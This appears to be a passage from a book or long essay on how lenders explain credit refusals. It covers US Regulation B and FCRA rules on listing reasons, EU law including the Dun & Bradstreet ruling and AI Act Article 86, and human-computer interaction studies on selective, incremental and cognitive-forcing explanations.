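American lenders were giving refused applicants short lists of reasons long before LIME and SHAP existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must give them. The applicant in the loan table got her loan, so her lender doesn't have to give her such a list, but it would have to give one to anyone the same model turned down.

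### Four reasons, more or less

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that a lender must disclose the "principal reasons" for a refusal. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB adds that giving more than four is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

The CFPB cites no research for the figure of four. The experiments that compared shorter and longer explanations used apartments, wines and mushrooms, not letters to people who had just been denied a loan. Four is close to common estimates of working-memory capacity, but applicants can reread their letters.

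The CFPB is stricter about the accuracy of a lender's stated reasons than about the length of the list. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and a lender with a scoring system may not leave out any principal reason. If five factors were principal reasons, the lender must name all five, even if the fifth is unhelpful. It must also name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to her credit.

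If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose the bankruptcy, and that one reason fully explains the decision. When a scoring system puts an applicant in a middle band and an officer then turns her down, the refusal letter must give reasons from both the score and the officer's review, though the CFPB advises giving no more than four in total.

An accurate reason can still be hard to use, because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess that the period was too short, but "number of accounts" could mean too many or too few. Someone who guessed wrong might close an account she should have kept.

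The Fair Credit Reporting Act does limit a different list, the key factors that lowered a person's credit score. The score summarises the person's borrowing record, and anyone who supplies it must name these factors. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers*, they must appear in order of importance and their total "shall not exceed 4". The number of recent credit inquiries must be included if it is a key factor, even when four others are already listed, so the list can have five entries.

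These factors explain the score, not the refusal, and the CFPB warns that disclosing them doesn't satisfy the ECOA. A refused applicant could therefore get five factors for her score and four reasons for the decision. Each list is short, but she has to read nine entries and work out why the two lists differ. The required order also makes accuracy harder, because an agency that ranked the factors by sampled SHAP scores would need enough samples to determine both which factors belong on the list and their order.

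### Two lawful lists for one refusal

Lenders also have some freedom in choosing the reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose a lender gives points for four factors, with more points for safer borrowers, and requires at least 60 points for approval.

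| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment history | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Debt ratio | 12 | 20 | 21 |
| Length of credit history | 9 | 15 | 16 |
| Income | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| **Total** | **45** | **62** | **79** |

Compared with people who just passed, she lost the most points on debt ratio (8), followed by credit history (6) and payment history (4). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on payment history (14), followed by debt ratio (9), credit history (7) and income (4). The second comparison would make income a reason, even though she scored higher on it than people who got the loan.

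The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either approach, but the two approaches can give different results, as the example shows. SHAP with a baseline of all applicants resembles the comparison with all applicants. Someone who asks why she was refused when others were approved would learn more from the comparison with people who just passed. If an accuracy rule doesn't specify the comparison, the lender can choose it.

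### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular confirming that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. Under the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), ticking a box on the checklist of common reasons in the regulation's sample forms is enough only if the reason is specific and was a principal reason for the decision. The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

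The withdrawal removed guidance about algorithms but did not change Regulation B, which still requires specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB then amended the regulation, effective July 21, 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the three main changes remove the test for policies with discriminatory effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special-purpose credit programs. None of them concerns the reasons for a refusal, and the sentence about four reasons was still in the commentary in August 2026. Advocacy groups have sued over the amendments, but according to the National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* (2026), no court had stopped them from taking effect.

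Colorado will instead require banks, from January 1, 2027, to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and to give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The full list could show an applicant that someone else's debt is in her file, even if that debt wasn't among the four main reasons for the refusal. It wouldn't show which entries mattered most, so a short list of reasons would still be useful to her.

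### Concise and intelligible in Europe

European law does not specify how many reasons an explanation must give. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case that began when a phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the company responsible must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied.

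Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A list of SHAP scores can't reliably supply that information, so the company would do better to change the relevant data and run the model again.

The ruling also requires the company, if it believes that the information contains trade secrets, to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. She can therefore receive a short explanation while someone with more time and expertise examines the full one.

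Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in certain important decisions, and of their main elements. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including most systems for judging whether people are creditworthy, but applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027. Because Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act from those duties, it is less clear when lenders must start answering requests for explanations.

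The terms "main elements" and "concise" limit how much a company should tell people, but they don't establish whether the company has chosen the right elements. The court's reference to the procedure actually applied does more to protect accuracy, because a lender could not comply by giving a short, clear account of a procedure it hadn't used.

### Greying out what readers find irrelevant

Designers can also shorten an explanation by asking what its readers want to see. Lai, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Selective Explanations* (2023) with an AI that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. LIME highlighted the words that had influenced each judgement. The researchers then greyed out the ones a reader would probably consider irrelevant.

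Participants first went through ten reviews. Some wrote down the words they thought important, while others accepted or rejected words that LIME had highlighted. A simple statistical model used these answers to predict which words each person would find relevant in new reviews.

In the first experiment, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them. Greying out words made no reliable difference to people's accuracy or to how often they followed the AI's mistakes. People with personalised explanations found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but they found the task more mentally demanding, probably because of the extra work beforehand.

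In the second experiment, which had 161 new participants, the researchers removed that work by greying out words according to a majority vote among people from the first experiment. About half the participants saw randomly chosen reviews, and the AI was again wrong about half the time. The results below are for that half of the participants. The last row isn't in the paper but follows from its other figures.

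| | Original explanations | Selective explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct judgements | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |

People rejected more of the AI's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct answers. But the other participants saw the same 20 reviews as in the first experiment, and selective explanations again made no reliable difference for them. If anything, their decisions tended to be worse. Those reviews may have been a poor test, because mistakes in the first experiment were concentrated in two of them. The benefit still needs to be confirmed with other reviews and other tasks.

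Lai and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the improvement. When the AI was wrong, only 35.9% of the words highlighted in the original explanations pointed to the right answer, compared with 43.5% of the words still highlighted after the greying. The participants who voted knew which words matter in a film review, and their votes added that knowledge to the display. This made the display a better guide to the review, but not necessarily to the model. Every group saw some kind of explanation, so the experiments can't show whether selective explanations work better than the AI's answer alone.

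The participants' knowledge had gaps too. Among those who accepted or rejected highlighted words, the ten words the system most often marked as irrelevant included "not" and "bad". A reader who skips a grey "not" could misread "not good" and may also fail to notice that the model gave weight to the word. People said they understood the AI better with selective explanations, but nobody tested whether they did.

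Lai and colleagues point out that removing words instead of greying them would make the display simpler but would hide more of what the model did. They recommend that people who need a faithful account, such as developers looking for faults, see the original explanation with the relevant parts highlighted.

### Preferences in a loan decision

*Selective Explanations* also suggests favouring surprising features, to help a developer find errors, or features that a refused applicant can change. It gives the example of putting the frequency of credit inquiries ahead of income, because applying for credit less often is easier than getting a large pay rise.

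This could help someone who wants to improve her chances, but the easiest changes may have little effect. In the loan table, recent credit inquiries added 3 points to the estimated risk and missed payments added 14. A refused applicant whose letter listed only the inquiries might spend a year avoiding new credit and gain very little. The letter would also break Regulation B's rule against omitting a principal reason. A lender can avoid both problems by listing the principal reasons first and then, under a separate heading, the easiest changes, with an estimate of each change's effect.

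Selecting features by officers' preferences could also hide a model's errors. If designers had asked the job counsellors in Wan and colleagues' experiment which features were relevant, the designers might have hidden college education, the feature on which the counsellors disagreed with the model. Decisions might have improved, but the counsellors would no longer have known that the model was treating graduates as a higher risk, so they would not have seen the error if the model had been wrong about them.

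### Building the model from familiar features

A designer who doesn't want to hide features can build the model only from features that people understand. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* with two datasets, one about customers leaving a telephone company and the other about telling smokers from non-smokers by physical measurements. About 30 people rated how well they understood each feature.

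For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on the five most informative features. They trained a second model on the five features that people understood best from a longer list of eight or nine informative ones. In the smoking data, age and weight replaced a liver enzyme and serum creatinine. Both kinds of model came with short explanations in words, based on SHAP scores.

In September 2026, 59 people rated explanations individually on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with familiar features scored only 1.03 points higher for the telephone data and 0.08 points higher for the smoking data, and both differences could have been due to chance. Another 60 people saw the explanations in pairs and chose the one they understood better. The estimated probability of choosing the explanation with familiar features was 64.5% for the telephone data and about 71.5% for the smoking data.

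People had a preference, but it may be weak, because a forced choice can reveal a difference too small to affect a rating. Rossberg and colleagues did not test whether people made better decisions, understood the model better, or noticed anything missing. Participants never saw the full set of features, so they could not judge whether the five were the most relevant.

The explanation shows all five features the model uses, so a lender with such a model could give reasons that were both familiar and accurate. But using so few features made the predictions less accurate. In the smoking data, the two five-feature models each had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on smokers and on non-smokers) of about 75.5%, while models with all 24 features averaged 83.1%. Rossberg and colleagues' conclusion that understandability only minimally reduces performance therefore holds between the two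 five-feature models, but not in comparison with the 24-feature models.

The researchers chose five features partly to limit the effort of reading. For the smoking data, that limit lowered accuracy by about 7.6 points, and choosing familiar features within it didn't lower accuracy further. The smaller models also mislabelled more non-smokers. About 71% of the people labelled as smokers did smoke when a model used all the features, but only about 56% did when it used five. For the telephone data, balanced accuracy didn't fall, but only about 49% of the customers predicted to leave did so, down from about 57% with all the features. A lender that wants a short explanation therefore has to check whether a small model is accurate enough. If it isn't, the lender should keep the larger model and state that the letter lists only part of what the model used.

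Some designers would go further and explain why a recommendation makes sense in the reader's own field instead of how the model produced it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) proposes using language models for this, sometimes putting "contextual plausibility" ahead of full algorithmic detail. For example, a nurse might read why a change of dose fits a patient's condition instead of seeing scores for age and blood pressure.

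The proposal draws on work with six nursing staff and interviews with six AI experts, and the designs are mock-ups, so there is no evidence yet that they improve decisions. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such explanations faithful is a problem. Readers often miss errors that sound plausible, so a label should distinguish a medical argument for a recommendation from the model's reasons.

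### Adding detail in steps

A display can also present an explanation in stages. In *Incremental XAI* (2024), Bo, Hao and Lim start with simple weights for typical cases and add corrections for unusual ones. For example, a lender might explain that each missed payment adds 4 points of risk and each £1,000 of debt adds 1. For self-employed applicants, it would change only the weight for debt, to 2. A loan officer would remember two numbers and one exception instead of two formulas.

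This design accommodates limited memory without oversimplifying the model. Bo and colleagues tested how faithful, memorable and understandable the explanations were, which doesn't establish that they improve decisions. The design also depends on readers reaching the extra step. An officer who learned only the basic weights would apply them to self-employed applicants and underestimate their risk, so the display should show the exception whenever it applies, without her having to ask.

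### Making readers think first

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people pay more attention to a decision. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The AI's advice appeared only on request, only after a delay, or only after people had made their own choice. People over-relied on the AI less with these designs than with ordinary explanations.

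People liked these designs less, however, and gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding thought, so the readers most likely to skim may gain least. A lender that chose its screens based on officers' preferences could easily reject the one that would prevent the most mistakes. The lender should also count how often officers turn down good advice, because a screen that made them reject all advice would eliminate over-reliance without improving their decisions.

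De Jong and colleagues (2025) proposed another form of cognitive forcing, partial explanations, which show some of the reasoning and leave the reader to work out the rest. In one of their tasks, finding the shortest route through a network, people can complete a partly drawn route and add up its length. But a credit officer who sees three of ten SHAP scores can't work out the other seven, so leaving them out would only deprive her of information. The lender could instead withhold the 47% until she has recorded her own estimate, and then show her all ten scores.

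None of these designs can be counted on to work elsewhere. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and classed the interventions' effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five, and absent or not explicit in six. Twenty of the experiments used novices, and only two used people with experience of the field or of AI. A lender would therefore need to test any of these screens on its own loan officers, using past loans with known outcomes.
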